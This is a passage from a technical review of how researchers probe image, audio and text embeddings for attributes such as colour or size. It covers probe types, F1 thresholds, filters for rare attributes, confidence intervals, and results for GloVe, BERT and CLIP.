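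This is because each similarity is, up to scaling, a weighted sum of the values in the image embedding. A list of about a thousand such sums preserves much of the original information whatever the texts mean. High accuracy from a list of attribute scores therefore does not prove that the meaning of the attributes produced it. The meaning of the words does add 5.7 points on ImageNet and more than 9 on a set of drawings, cartoons and other renditions, but fewer than 3 on a set of especially difficult photographs.

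### When a linear probe misses what is there

All these controls guard against reading too much into a high score. The opposite error is a low score for an attribute that the embedding does contain. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, looked for such cases in CLAP, which does for sound and text what CLIP does for images and text. They compared a linear probe with a small neural network and with a kernel probe, which predicts from an example's similarity to stored training examples. They used five collections of sounds, from white noise to full songs. The ranges of R² across the collections were:

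| Property | Linear | Neural network | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation time | 0.67 to 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.97 | 0.75 to 0.99 |
| Loudness | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Spectral centroid | below −1 to 0.43 | 0.40 to 0.98 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| Relative pitch | 0.36 to 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.00 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

The spectral centroid is the average frequency of a sound in hertz, weighted by strength. Loudness was roughly linear, but the linear probe failed on the centroid in four of the five collections while the other probes recovered it. Martel and colleagues conclude that the centroid generally lies on a curved surface in the embedding space. The linear probe mostly worked for relative pitch, which is the centroid on a logarithmic scale, 12 log₂(centroid / 440). As with the Othello pieces, whether the representation looks linear seems to depend on the choice of label.

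Some of the failure, however, probably comes from how Martel and colleagues trained the linear probe. A linear probe with a bias can always predict the average, which gives an R² of about 0. On white noise, the probe had about 80,000 training examples for 513 parameters and still scored below −1, so training must have stopped far from the best linear fit. The targets run into thousands of hertz, but at their learning rate of 0.001, the optimiser changes each weight by only about 0.001 per step.

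The relative-pitch result also suggests that some of the linear probe's failure to predict the centroid comes from how it was trained. On white noise, the linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with relative pitch. If the centroids are spread evenly from 500 to 5,000 hertz, the range from which the filter settings came, frequency and its logarithm have a correlation of about 0.96. Rescaling the relative-pitch probe's output would then give a linear probe that explains more than 80% of the variation in the centroid. Solving the regression exactly, or rescaling the targets before training, would show how much of the failure is due to training.

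Relative pitch in full songs is a more convincing case of a linear probe missing information. The linear probe scored 0.36 and the kernel probe 0.70, on a scale where training problems of this kind are less likely. Loudness, by contrast, is absent from the embeddings of some other audio models. All three probes scored about 0 or below on Wav2Vec2, WavLM-Large and MERT, which Martel and colleagues attribute to these models evening out the volume before or during encoding.

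*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), which probes encoders of brain scans, repeats every linear probe with a small neural network. If the network does no better, the linear score is unlikely to underestimate how well the property can be recovered from the embedding. Datasets of attributes such as colour and size are often too small for this check.

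## How a threshold is chosen for each attribute

A fitted probe gives every concept a score. To decide from these scores which attributes an encoder represents, such as stripes but not sizes, researchers set three values, and papers often call each of them a threshold. The label cut-off turns a graded label into a yes or a no before training. For example, a bird species might count as white-bellied if its CUB value is at least 50%. The threshold, as the term is used here, turns the probe's score for one concept into a yes or a no. The pass mark is the result a probe must reach for the researcher to report the whole attribute as recovered, such as an F1 above 0.5 on held-out concepts. Changing any of these values can change which attributes are reported as recovered, even though the embeddings stay the same.

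### The label cut-off

Suppose five species have CUB values of 80, 60, 45, 30 and 5 for a white belly. A cut-off of 50 gives two positives and a cut-off of 25 gives four. A probe trained on the stricter labels learns to find birds that most people call white-bellied, while one trained on the looser labels also learns to include doubtful cases. The choice of cut-off may therefore decide whether a probe reaches the pass mark.

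A cut-off also discards information. In *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, Akata, Reed and colleagues (2014) give the example of size scores of 2 for a rat, 10 for a monkey and 90 for a whale. As yes-or-no labels for "big", these become 0, 0 and 1, which loses the difference between rat and monkey. They also used attributes to recognise 50 bird species without any training pictures of them. With CUB's graded values and features from the GoogLeNet network, they identified 50.1% of the birds correctly. When they converted the values to yes or no with a cut-off around the mean, accuracy fell to 37.8%.

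Oneata and colleagues split Binder's ratings at the median for a side test, which makes about half of the concepts positive for every attribute, even if people think of only a few as large or patterned. The split raises F1 by raising the chance level. Probes on CLIP's text encoder averaged an F1 of 72.5 on the split ratings and 54.4 on the McRae attributes, so a pass mark of 70 would favour Binder's attributes. Chance F1 is 50.6 on the split ratings and 11.4 on the McRae attributes, and subtracting it reverses the order, to 21.9 and 43.0. Subtraction somewhat favours the McRae attributes, because a probe that starts from 50.6 can gain at most 49.4 points. The probes achieved 44% of the possible gain on Binder's attributes and 49% on McRae's, a much smaller difference than in either pair of scores.

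The split can also change which encoder looks better. On the full ratings, the image encoder DINOv2 had a lower typical error than GloVe (0.80 points against 0.89). On the split ratings, GloVe had a slightly higher F1 (73.9 against 73.2). After the split, a rating just above the median and a rating of 6 get the same label, so the F1 score doesn't reflect whether a probe can tell them apart.

Researchers can avoid the label cut-off by predicting the graded values directly or by comparing rankings, as Leemann and colleagues did with CUB. In *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025), the target for a McRae feature is how many of 30 participants listed it.

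### Ten concepts and one threshold

Suppose a probe for "is yellow" gives ten held-out concepts the following scores, where a plus marks a concept that really is yellow:

0.90+, 0.70+, 0.45−, 0.40+, 0.35−, 0.30−, 0.20−, 0.15−, 0.10−, 0.05−

If every score at or above the threshold counts as a yes, the results are:

| Threshold | Predicted yellow | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
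| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.45 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The probe and its scores are the same in every row. With a pass mark of 0.75, "is yellow" is recovered at thresholds of 0.50 and 0.40 but not at 0.45 or 0.30.

Most software uses a threshold of 0.5 by default. If the scores are accurate probabilities, this threshold gives the more likely answer for each concept and therefore the fewest errors. But for a rare attribute, the more likely answer is nearly always no. About 4% of the THINGS concepts lay eggs, so a concept with a score of 0.40 is about nine times as likely to lay eggs as an average one, but a threshold of 0.5 still rejects it. If the embedding holds only partial evidence of the attribute, no concept may reach 0.5. F1 is then 0 even if the probe ranks the egg-laying animals at the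 top.

Oneata and colleagues do not report tuning their thresholds. They used scikit-learn's default logistic regression, which answers yes when the predicted probability is 0.5 or higher. Precision was higher than recall for 15 of their 17 encoders (68.7% against 57.2% for Gemma). A threshold that is too high for F1 would tend to produce this pattern, so a lower one might have raised some F1 scores. But the gain could be small, because probes without regularisation tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, which leaves few concepts in between.

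### Why the best threshold is half the best F1

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows where to set the threshold. Its simplest result assumes calibrated scores, meaning that 30% of the concepts with a score of 0.3 have the attribute, and likewise for every other score.

Let a be the number of concepts that have the attribute, c the number that the probe predicts to have it, and t the number of correct predictions among those c. Precision is t/c and recall is t/a, which gives

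F1 = 2t / (a + c).

Now lower the threshold a little, so that m more concepts, all with a score of about s, become positive predictions. Because the scores are calibrated, sm of them really have the attribute, and the new value is

F1 = 2(t + sm) / (a + c + m).

Suppose lowering the threshold accepts m more items with score s, and a fraction s of them have the attribute. This adds 2sm to the numerator of F1 and m to the denominator, which raises F1 if 2s is larger than the current F1 and lowers it if 2s is smaller. The threshold should therefore be lowered until 2s equals F1, so the best threshold is half the best attainable F1. For a probe whose best attainable F1 is 0.6, the best threshold is 0.3. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only for a perfect probe.

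The theorem is about averages over many concepts, so it can fail on a sample of ten, where the only concept with a score of 0.40 either is yellow or isn't. The best F1 for these ten is 0.86, but a threshold of half that, 0.43, gives an F1 of only 0.67. If there were thousands of concepts, with these ten scores in equal numbers and every score calibrated, an average of 3.6 in every ten would be yellow, because the ten scores sum to 3.6. The top five scores sum to 2.8, so accepting the concepts with those scores would give an F1 of 2 × 2.8 / (3.6 + 5) = 0.65, the highest for any threshold. Half of 0.65 is 0.33, which lies between the fifth score, 0.35, and the sixth, 0.30, so a threshold of 0.33 accepts those same five scores.

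When the threshold is chosen to maximise F1, the prediction for a concept depends on the other concepts in the test. Lipton and colleagues consider an example with a probability of 0.1. If it has the highest score in its group, the best rule accepts it. If nearly all the others have a score of 0.5, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is 0.33, so the rule rejects it.

They also warn that maximising F1 can make a classifier that has learned nothing answer yes every time. Suppose a probe gives every concept the same score, equal to the prevalence b. Of c positive predictions, bc are correct on average, so the expected F1 is 2bc / (a + c), where a is the number of concepts that have the attribute. This rises with c, so F1 is highest when the probe answers yes for every concept. It is then 2b / (1 + b), which is 0.67 for an attribute with a prevalence of 50% and 0.18 for one with 10%.

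An average score over many attributes can hide probes that predict their attribute too often. Lipton and colleagues trained a classifier to assign 26,853 subject tags to medical articles and chose thresholds to maximise the average F1 per tag. The classifier then predicted several very rare tags for more than a third of the test articles. One was "Platypus", which had a threshold of 0.0002 and a best F1 of 0.0005. A researcher who tunes thresholds for hundreds of attributes should therefore check how often each probe predicts its attribute.

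The half-of-F1 rule fails if the scores aren't calibrated, which is common with rare attributes because researchers often balance the training data. de Senneville and colleagues, for example, trained each of their probes for the VAW attributes on 16 positive and 16 negative examples. For these probes, a score of 0.5 means the evidence favours neither answer. If the attribute's real prevalence is 5%, the actual probability is also 5% at that score, and about 32% at a score of 0.9. (The actual odds are the score's odds, s / (1 − s), multiplied by the odds of the prevalence, here 0.05 / 0.95.) The default threshold of 0.5 therefore tends to be too low for a probe trained on a balanced mix, although it tends to be too high for one trained on the natural mix. Class weights have the same effect as balanced samples. For uncalibrated scores, Lipton and colleagues prove a more general rule, which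 accepts a score if the ratio of positives to negatives at that score is at least t / (a + c − t), calculated for the best threshold.

### Setting the threshold on validation data

Researchers usually try many thresholds and keep the one with the highest F1. If they do this on the test concepts, the reported F1 is too high, because the threshold partly fits chance features of that sample. The threshold chosen for the ten concepts, 0.40, gives an F1 of 0.86 on them but 0.64 in the imagined population with the same scores. Researchers therefore have to choose the threshold on validation data, which are labelled examples used neither to fit the weights nor to report the result.

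Choosing a threshold on validation data can also give a poor result if the attribute is rare. Suppose a probe is useless, and 15 of the 371 validation concepts (a fifth of THINGS) have the attribute. Answering yes to everything gives an F1 of 0.08. But if even one of the ten highest-scoring concepts has the attribute, which happens by luck about a third of the time, a threshold just below that concept gives a higher F1. The researcher would then pick a high threshold that does worse on new concepts. Lipton and colleagues show that the risk of such mistakes persists until the number of examples passes about (1 − b) / b², where b is the attribute's prevalence. For a prevalence of 4%, that is 600 examples.

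### Thresholds that get the count right

The threshold with the best F1 may not give the most accurate count of how many things have an attribute. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, measured the difference on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Experts had labelled the sentences for 19 values, such as achievement and security. The classifier was a group of fully trained text encoders rather than a linear probe, but it also gives a probability for each label and needs a threshold.

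With the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier found 39% fewer mentions of values than the experts had. With a single threshold chosen to maximise the average F1 on validation data, it found 28% more. Yeste and Rosso then gave each value its own threshold, set so that the classifier labelled the same share of validation sentences as the experts had. With these prevalence-matched thresholds, the total on the test sentences was within 1% of the experts' total. The average F1 was almost the same for the single threshold and the prevalence-matched ones (0.335 and 0.336), compared with 0.284 for the default. Separate thresholds that maximised each value's F1 reached 0.338, so nearly all the gain in F1 came from moving away from the default, not from setting a threshold for each value.

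F1 favours overcounting because it ignores correct negatives. The half-of-F1 rule predicts a threshold of about 0.17 for this classifier. Yeste and Rosso found higher thresholds, between 0.23 and 0.29, because the classifier was overconfident in that range. Only 18–20% of the sentences with those scores expressed the value, which is close to the rule's prediction. At these thresholds, the classifier labels many sentences as expressing the value when they probably don't.

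Prevalence matching can get the total right because false positives and misses cancel out. For the ten concepts, it would accept the three highest scores, since three concepts are yellow. The count is then right, but with one false positive and one miss, F1 is only 0.67. The method also depends on new data resembling the validation data. For documents from a single source language, the matched thresholds gave totals off by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%. Some of that error may come from the labels, since each language had its own team of annotators, who found values in 30% of the English sentences but 86% of the Hebrew ones.

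### Reusing thresholds in new combinations

A threshold for "is red" would be more useful if it also worked in searches that combine attributes, such as red things with stripes. In *ProbeScout*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in an image search system. They trained eight small probes per attribute, some of them non-linear, on frozen SigLIP embeddings, using labels from a vision-language model. They then ran 12 searches for new pairs of attributes, such as "Hyundai" and "SUV", without retraining. An image counted as a match if it passed each attribute's original threshold.

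The average F1 was 63.7, compared with 38.7 for a baseline that averaged the similarities between the image and the names of the attributes. Scores varied widely between searches. The F1 was 93.3 for Ford sedans but 24.3 for Dodge SUVs, even though the system ranked the images for the Dodge search very well, with an average precision of 86.2 out of 100. (Average precision, explained below, measures a ranking without any threshold.) Cutting that ranking at a different point would have given a much higher F1, so the low score came from the reused thresholds rather than from the information the probes recovered from the embeddings. Lv and colleagues note that the training images for different attributes overlapped too little to calibrate the pairs jointly.

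### Measures that need no threshold

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a random positive has a higher score than a random negative. The ten concepts include 3 positives and 7 negatives, which make 21 pairs. One pair is in the wrong order, because a positive scores 0.40 and a negative scores 0.45, so the area is 20/21, or 0.95. Random scores would give about 0.5 at any prevalence.

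Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each positive in the ranking. Among the ten concepts, the positives are in places 1, 2 and 4, where the precision is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the average precision is 0.92. A random ranking gives an average precision roughly equal to the attribute's prevalence, so average precision, like F1, is hard to compare between common and rare attributes.

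ROC area and average precision can disagree sharply for rare attributes. For example, a probe might rank 1,000 concepts, 10 of them striped, with 40 plain concepts above all the striped ones and the other 950 below them. The ROC area is 0.96, because each striped concept ranks above 950 of the 990 plain ones. The average precision is only 0.12, and the best possible F1 is 0.33. ROC area can show whether the embedding contains any information about stripes, but average precision is a better guide to whether the probe could pick out the striped things.

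Neither measure removes the problem of small samples. *FRAME* (2026), which uses probes to find objects in a stored scene by their attributes, reports the number of validation positives next to the average precision of each of its 47 probes. The probe for "bed" has an average precision of 1.000, but this was measured on only five positives.

Herasimchyk and colleagues avoid a score threshold in another way. For each concept, they take the ten McRae features with the highest predicted values and compute F1 against the features that people listed. BERT's word embeddings scored 0.25, against 0.01 for a random baseline. Always taking ten features limits the F1 a concept can reach, since McRae concepts have between 6 and 26 features. A perfect ranking gives 0.75 for a concept with 6 features and 0.56 for one with 26. F1 is also computed for each concept instead of each attribute, so it can't show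 whether "is yellow" in particular was recovered.

### The pass mark

Even a measure without a threshold needs a pass mark before it yields a list. Oneata and colleagues set none, but they published scores for four example attributes, in F1 points above chance. For Gemma these were 75.7 for "has 4 legs", 71.8 for "tastes sweet", 51.0 for "is dangerous" and 49.7 for "made of wood". For CLIP's text encoder they were 71.6, 59.8, 38.9 and 43.8. Three round pass marks give three different lists:

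| Pass mark | Recovered from Gemma | Recovered from CLIP's text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | All four | Four legs, sweet, wood |
| 50 | Four legs, sweet, dangerous | Four legs, sweet |
| 60 | Four legs, sweet | Four legs |

At a threshold of 50, Gemma's list includes "is dangerous" but not "made of wood", although their scores differ by only 1.3 points. Such a list is hard to interpret without the scores.

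The choice of criterion can matter more than the threshold's value. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (Quigley, 2026) applied two criteria to the same GloVe and word2vec embeddings. The strict one requires that some weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates, plus a constant, equal exactly 1 for every concept with the feature and 0 for every other concept. No feature met it. The looser one requires only that a flat boundary separate the two groups, and most features met it.

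Neither list is a good summary of what the embeddings contain. The looser criterion uses the same concepts for fitting and testing, so Cover's theorem implies that even random labels could often meet it. Embeddings that very nearly meet the strict criterion still fail it. Quigley found that embeddings forced to meet it could keep 98–99% of the original embeddings' variance on the feature norms, but only 80–83% on a larger set of categories from the dictionary database WordNet.

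A threshold can also require an attribute to be selected consistently across different splits of the data. *Semantic-Inductive Attribute Selection for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) uses this kind of threshold to choose attributes for recognising classes that have no training pictures. It keeps an attribute only if the selection method picks it in at least a set number of folds, which ranges from one to five. A minimum of one fold kept almost every attribute in several datasets, including CUB, so it did little to remove noisy ones. A minimum of five risked dropping attributes needed to recognise the unseen classes. Three or four usually gave the best balance between a short list and accurate recognition.

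## Why attributes with few examples are filtered out

Most attributes in feature norms have too few positive examples to give a meaningful score at any threshold. An attribute's number of positive examples, called its support, averages only 2.87 concepts in the McRae norms. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that 67% of the 2,526 attributes occur with a single concept and 80% with one or two.

A probe can't be both trained and tested on a feature that occurs with only one concept, because the only positive example can't be in both the training set and the test set. Such features make up about 23% of the 7,259 pairs of concept and feature in the norms. Herasimchyk and colleagues also tried to predict the McRae features of held-out concepts from those same features. Even with the answers as input, F1 on the ten top-ranked features was only 0.27, barely above the 0.25 for BERT's embeddings. They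 attribute the low score to sparse labels, but their regression method also compresses the input to 25 dimensions, so other kinds of probe might score higher.

Adding concepts only partly solves the shortage of examples per feature. The Buchanan norms cover 4,436 concepts, about eight times as many as McRae's, but 37% of their features still occur with only one concept and 52% with one or two.

### The filters in use

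Researchers therefore drop attributes that have fewer than a set number of examples. *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?* (Lucy and Gauthier, 2017) kept only features that applied to at least five concepts, which left 267 of the McRae features. The same rule left 775 of the 2,725 features in the newer norms by Devereux and colleagues. This share is larger partly because those norms include a feature if two participants named it, whereas the McRae norms required five.

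Most features still have only a few positives after this filter, so Lucy and Gauthier call a plain logistic regression "extremely prone to overfitting". They chose the strength of the L2 penalty for each feature by leaving out one concept at a time and predicting it from the rest. They averaged the results for positives and negatives separately, so that five positives counted as much as 500 negatives.

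The 278 attributes used by Oneata and colleagues passed the same cut-off in the original norms, before GPT-4o's labels added more positive examples. With those labels, the attributes' average chance score was 11.4 F1 points. Chance F1 is about equal to prevalence (the share of concepts with the attribute), so the average attribute had roughly 210 positives among 1,854 concepts.

The usual filter for the CUB bird photographs comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which describes classifiers that predict a bird's attributes and then infer its species from them. A single crowd worker had labelled each photograph, and workers might disagree about whether a belly was red or rufous. The paper therefore gives every photograph of a species the labels chosen by majority vote within that species. It then keeps only attributes present in at least 10 of the 200 species, which reduces the number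 of attributes from 312 to 112. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) explains that sparser attributes have too few positive training examples to be predictable. The filter remains standard practice, according to Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*.

After the vote, all photographs of a species have the same label, so ten species provide only ten independent examples of an attribute, even though they correspond to about 590 photographs. Researchers testing on unseen species should therefore count examples by species.

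De Senneville and colleagues kept 570 of the 620 attributes for everyday objects in VAW, dropping those with fewer than 16 training and test samples. This cut-off matches the number of positive examples they used to train each probe.

### What five positives do to a score

When an attribute has five positive concepts and the data is split into five folds, each test fold contains one positive. The probe trains on the other four and either finds the fifth or misses it, so recall in each fold is 1 or 0. F1 is 0 if the probe misses the positive, and if it finds it, F1 is 1 with no false positives, 0.67 with one and 0.50 with two. Recall averaged over the five folds can only be a multiple of 0.2, and a single concept can change it by that much. Repeating the procedure with new folds reduces the effect of any particular split, but every repeat still uses the same five positives.

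The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if researchers drew new concepts. For a recall of r measured on n positives, it is

√(r(1 − r) / n).

For a recall of 0.6, this is 0.22 with five positives and 0.07 with fifty. The last column of the table gives a 95% Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that also works for small samples:

| Positives | Found | Standard error | 95% interval for recall |
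|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.23 to 0.88 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| 25 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.41 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.07 | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| 335 | 201 | 0.03 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

These figures hold only if the positives are independent. If four of the five are birds, a probe that recognises birds will probably find all four, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The more common interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for rare attributes. If a probe finds three of five positives, the interval for recall runs from 0.17 to 1.03, although recall cannot exceed 1. If it finds all five, the standard error is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.57 to 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals of this kind, which rely on the central limit theorem and therefore need many independent samples. The paper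 also found that bootstrap intervals, which are computed from many random resamples of the data, perform poorly on small samples. One reason is that when a probe finds all five positives, every resample of those five also has a recall of 1, so the bootstrap interval has no width either.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* adds that the theorem does not apply to F-scores, because they aren't simple averages. There is a way round this for a single probe. Let J be the number of correct positive predictions divided by the total of correct positives, false alarms and misses. J is a proportion, known as the Jaccard index, and

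F1 = 2J / (1 + J).

A researcher can estimate the uncertainty in F1 by computing a Wilson interval for the Jaccard index, J, and converting both ends to F1. Suppose a probe finds three of five positives and raises two false alarms. J is then 3/7 and F1 is 0.60, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.86. If all the counts were ten times as large, F1 would still be 0.60, but the interval would run from 0.48 to 0.71. The first interval extends well below a pass mark of 0.5, while the second extends only slightly below it.

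### Prevalence moves the floor

The baseline F1 also depends on how common an attribute is. A probe that answers yes for every concept has an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), where b is the share of concepts with the attribute. This baseline is 0.09 for "lays eggs" (83 of the 1,854 concepts) and 0.31 for "tastes good" (335). An F1 of 0.50 is therefore 45% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score for "lays eggs", but only 28% for "tastes good".

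Prevalence also changes the F1 of a probe that has learned something. Suppose a probe finds 80% of the positives and wrongly accepts 5% of the negatives. For "tastes good", it would have 268 hits and about 76 false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.79. For "lays eggs", it would have about 66 hits and 89 false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.56. For an attribute with five positives among the same 1,854 concepts, it would have 4 hits and about 92 false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.08. The three probes separate positives from negatives equally well, but ranking them by F1 would make it seem that the embedding represents taste much better than egg-laying and hardly represents the rarest attribute.

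F1 selectivity only partly corrects for this, since it is still 0.61 for "tastes good" and 0.51 for "lays eggs". Subtracting the F1 score of a classifier that always answers yes instead gives 0.48 and 0.47.

The choice of baseline also affects the results of Oneata and colleagues. Their untrained image encoder had an average F1 of 26.8, which is 15.4 points above random guessing. Always answering yes would score at most 20.5 on average, given an average prevalence of 11.4%, so the encoder's lead over that baseline may be little more than 6 points.

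### Averages across attributes

Studies usually condense hundreds of F1 scores into one average. Oneata and colleagues use macro F1, a plain average in which every attribute has the same weight. Lipton and colleagues argue that this gives rare attributes more influence than it seems to. They consider one attribute with a prevalence of 50% and another with 10%. If the probes for both always answer yes, their average F1 is 0.42. A perfect probe for the rare attribute would raise the average to 0.84, while a perfect probe for the common one would raise it only to 0.59, because the common attribute's F1 is already 0.67.

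A support-weighted average weights each attribute's F1 by its number of positive examples. If "lays eggs" scores 0.56 and "tastes good" 0.79, the plain average is 0.67 and the weighted one 0.74, because "tastes good" has 80% of the weight. Micro F1 gives common attributes even more influence by pooling the hits, misses and false alarms of all attributes into one calculation, so a probe that never finds a rare attribute hardly lowers the score. The plain average is better for judging which attributes an embedding contains, provided that each attribute has enough positive examples for its score to be meaningful.

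A stricter cut-off also usually raises the average F1 score with no change to the encoder, because rare attributes tend to have low F1 scores even when the probe separates them well. Averages from studies with different cut-offs are therefore not comparable.

### What the filter removes

Requiring a minimum number of examples favours attributes that whole categories share. "Has feathers" passes the filter because the norms include many birds, while a feature that sets one bird apart from the others does not. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that feature norms are almost inevitably sparse, since features that applied to most concepts would not distinguish them. The filter removes many distinctive features, and the remaining probes could often succeed by recognising the category.

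Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues (2015), in *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, dealt with part of this problem by removing attributes that matched a category, such as "has feathers" for birds and "lives in water" for fish. They also required 25 positive examples instead of five. This left only 20 properties from the McRae norms, 7 of which were categories such as "a bird". The other 13 included five colours (black, brown, green, white and yellow), along with "large", "small", "long" and "round", but no patterns such as stripes or spots. A study with this cut-off can't test patterns. Lowering the cut-off to five lets more of them in, but makes the scores much less reliable. The data don't determine whether 5, 10 or 25 is the right cut-off.

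The majority vote in CUB can remove attributes that are not rare. Saralajew and colleagues note that it erases differences within a species, for example between the sexes. If 40% of the photographs of every species showed some marking, the marking would have about 4,700 positive photographs but would lose the vote in all 200 species, and the filter would drop it as too sparse. Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels match the original labels for about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. Agreement rose only to 84% for labels that the workers had marked as definite, so careless labelling is unlikely to be the main cause of the mismatch.

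### False successes among hundreds of probes

Even after filtering, enough attributes remain for some probes to succeed by chance. If a researcher tests 278 attributes at the 5% level, where a useless probe passes one time in twenty, about 14 would pass even if none were recoverable. These false successes may come in groups because the attributes overlap. A chance pattern that helps a probe for "has wings" will probably also help one for "flies".

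Attributes can also pass a fixed threshold by chance, and rare ones do so most often. If a probe ranks concepts at random and only five of them are positive, its ROC area reaches 0.70 about 6% of the time. Among 278 such attributes, about 17 would appear to be recovered. If each had fifty positives, almost none would. Without a filter, the top of a ranked list of attributes may therefore contain many rare ones that scored well by chance.

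The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 278 = 0.00018, which keeps the chance of even one false success at or below 5%. It also misses many real but weak results. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false successes among the attributes that pass, which suits a study that aims to list recovered attributes.

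### What to report

For each attribute, a careful report gives the support, counted in held-out units such as concepts or species, the score from always answering yes, and an interval around the probe's score. Oneata and colleagues publish 95% bootstrap intervals for each type of attribute, such as colour or taste, and the number of attributes in each type. These figures help compare types, but they do not show how reliable the score is for a single attribute such as "is yellow".

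Reporting intervals can change a conclusion. Lucy and Gauthier compared the median F1 of features about categories and functions with that of features about perception. The interval for the first group's lead was 7.7 to 24.0 points with one set of GloVe embeddings and 7.1 to 20.6 with word2vec. With a second set of GloVe embeddings, trained on less text, it was −1.3 to 15.7, so the data were compatible with no difference.

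The report should repeat the main result at several cut-offs, such as 5, 10, 25 and 50 positive examples. If an encoder leads at 5 but not at 25, its lead depends on attributes with unreliable scores. The report should list attributes below the lowest cut-off as "not tested", because a missing score is not evidence that the embedding lacks the attribute.

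## Which attributes can be recovered from the name of an object

When a probe receives only the embedding of a name such as "rose", nearly every attribute it predicts is one that the name implies without stating. Probes recover most of these attributes better than chance and do best on categories, such as "mammal". The evidence on colour and size is more scattered because the studies used different models, labels and measures.

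### Word vectors and BERT

Rubinstein and colleagues (2015) and Lucy and Gauthier (2017) probed static word embeddings and found that the probes predicted an object's category much more accurately than its other properties. The probes were weak at predicting perceptual properties such as colour. Models seemed to learn from text what kind of thing a word names, but little about how the thing looks. However, Oneata and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Sommerauer and Fokkens could also predict attributes that cut across categories, such as being dangerous.

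Da and Kasai (2019), in *Cracking the Contextual Commonsense Code*, compared GloVe with BERT on 597 attributes from the norms of Devereux and colleagues. They tested a logistic classifier for each attribute on one left-out object at a time. The median F1 scores by type of attribute were:

| Embedding | Visual | Other senses | Function | Encyclopaedic | Category | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
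| GloVe | 46.2 | 49.0 | 44.4 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 46.1 |
| BERT | 83.3 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 76.2 | 100 | 82.7 |

BERT's lead is probably weak evidence of what it encodes for a name alone, because its input was a sentence that joined the object to the attribute, such as "A shirt is made of cotton." A classifier could succeed if BERT's embeddings merely differ between ordinary and odd sentences. When Oneata and colleagues gave BERT general sentences about each object, it scored 33.8 F1 points above chance, compared with 39.1 for GloVe. They tried only two ways of extracting BERT's vectors, so a better one may exist.

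The GloVe row is a fairer test of names. Categories score far higher than everything else, but visual attributes score slightly higher than functions and clearly higher than encyclopaedic facts, which doesn't fit the idea that text lacks visual information in particular. Da and Kasai name visual and perceptual properties as a weakness of BERT, although in their own results BERT does worst on encyclopaedic properties.

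### Reporting bias and typical colours

The usual explanation for weak results on colour is reporting bias, people's tendency to leave out what is obvious. Because people rarely write that a banana is yellow, a model trained to predict missing words in their text may assign "green" a higher probability than "yellow" before "banana".

Reporting bias weakens the evidence that bananas are yellow but does not remove it. Some texts describe ordinary bananas, and a probe trained on labelled examples can combine many faint clues. The bias should therefore reduce accuracy more when a model has to guess the colour word than when a trained probe predicts the colour from the embedding.

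Alper and colleagues tested this guess on 52 words with a typical colour, 15 fruits and vegetables, and 109 objects with a typical shape. BERT and similar models filled the blank in phrases such as "A picture of a [blank] banana" with one of nine colours. CLIP's text encoder can't fill blanks, so the researchers invented a method they call Stroop probing. It compares the embedding of the phrase with the blank to its embedding with each colour inserted, and picks the colour that changes the embedding least, on the assumption that a fitting colour disturbs it less than an incongruous one. The method is named after the Stroop effect in psychology, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" when it is printed in blue.

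| Text encoder | Trained with images | Colour, 52 words | Colour, fruit and vegetables | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | No | 49% | 47% | 59% |
| RoBERTa-large | No | 47% | 40% | 43% |
| CLIP | Yes | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| FLAVA | Yes | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | Yes | 94% | 80% | 85% |

On the fruit and vegetables, 80% is 12 right out of 15 and 47% is 7 out of 15, and the 95% intervals for these scores overlap. The results on the longer lists make the difference convincing. All the scores are somewhat too high, because each is the best result from many phrasings, and the best phrasing was chosen using the same words it was scored on.

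CLIP's advantage was specific to visual properties. In a test of choosing a sentence's missing verb from ten options, BERT-large was right 91% of the time and CLIP 13%, which is close to chance.

CLIP's advantage could still have come from its training captions, if captions mention colours more faithfully than other text does. Alper and colleagues checked this on LAION, the collection of captioned images used to train OpenCLIP, and concluded that a lack of reporting bias in captions can't be the main explanation, which leaves the images. Training with images did not always help this much. VisualBERT and LXMERT, which process text and images together in one encoder, got 31–47% of the colours right from text alone, against 27–35% for BERT in the same comparison.

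None of this shows that yellow is missing from BERT's embedding of "banana", since a trained probe might still recover it.

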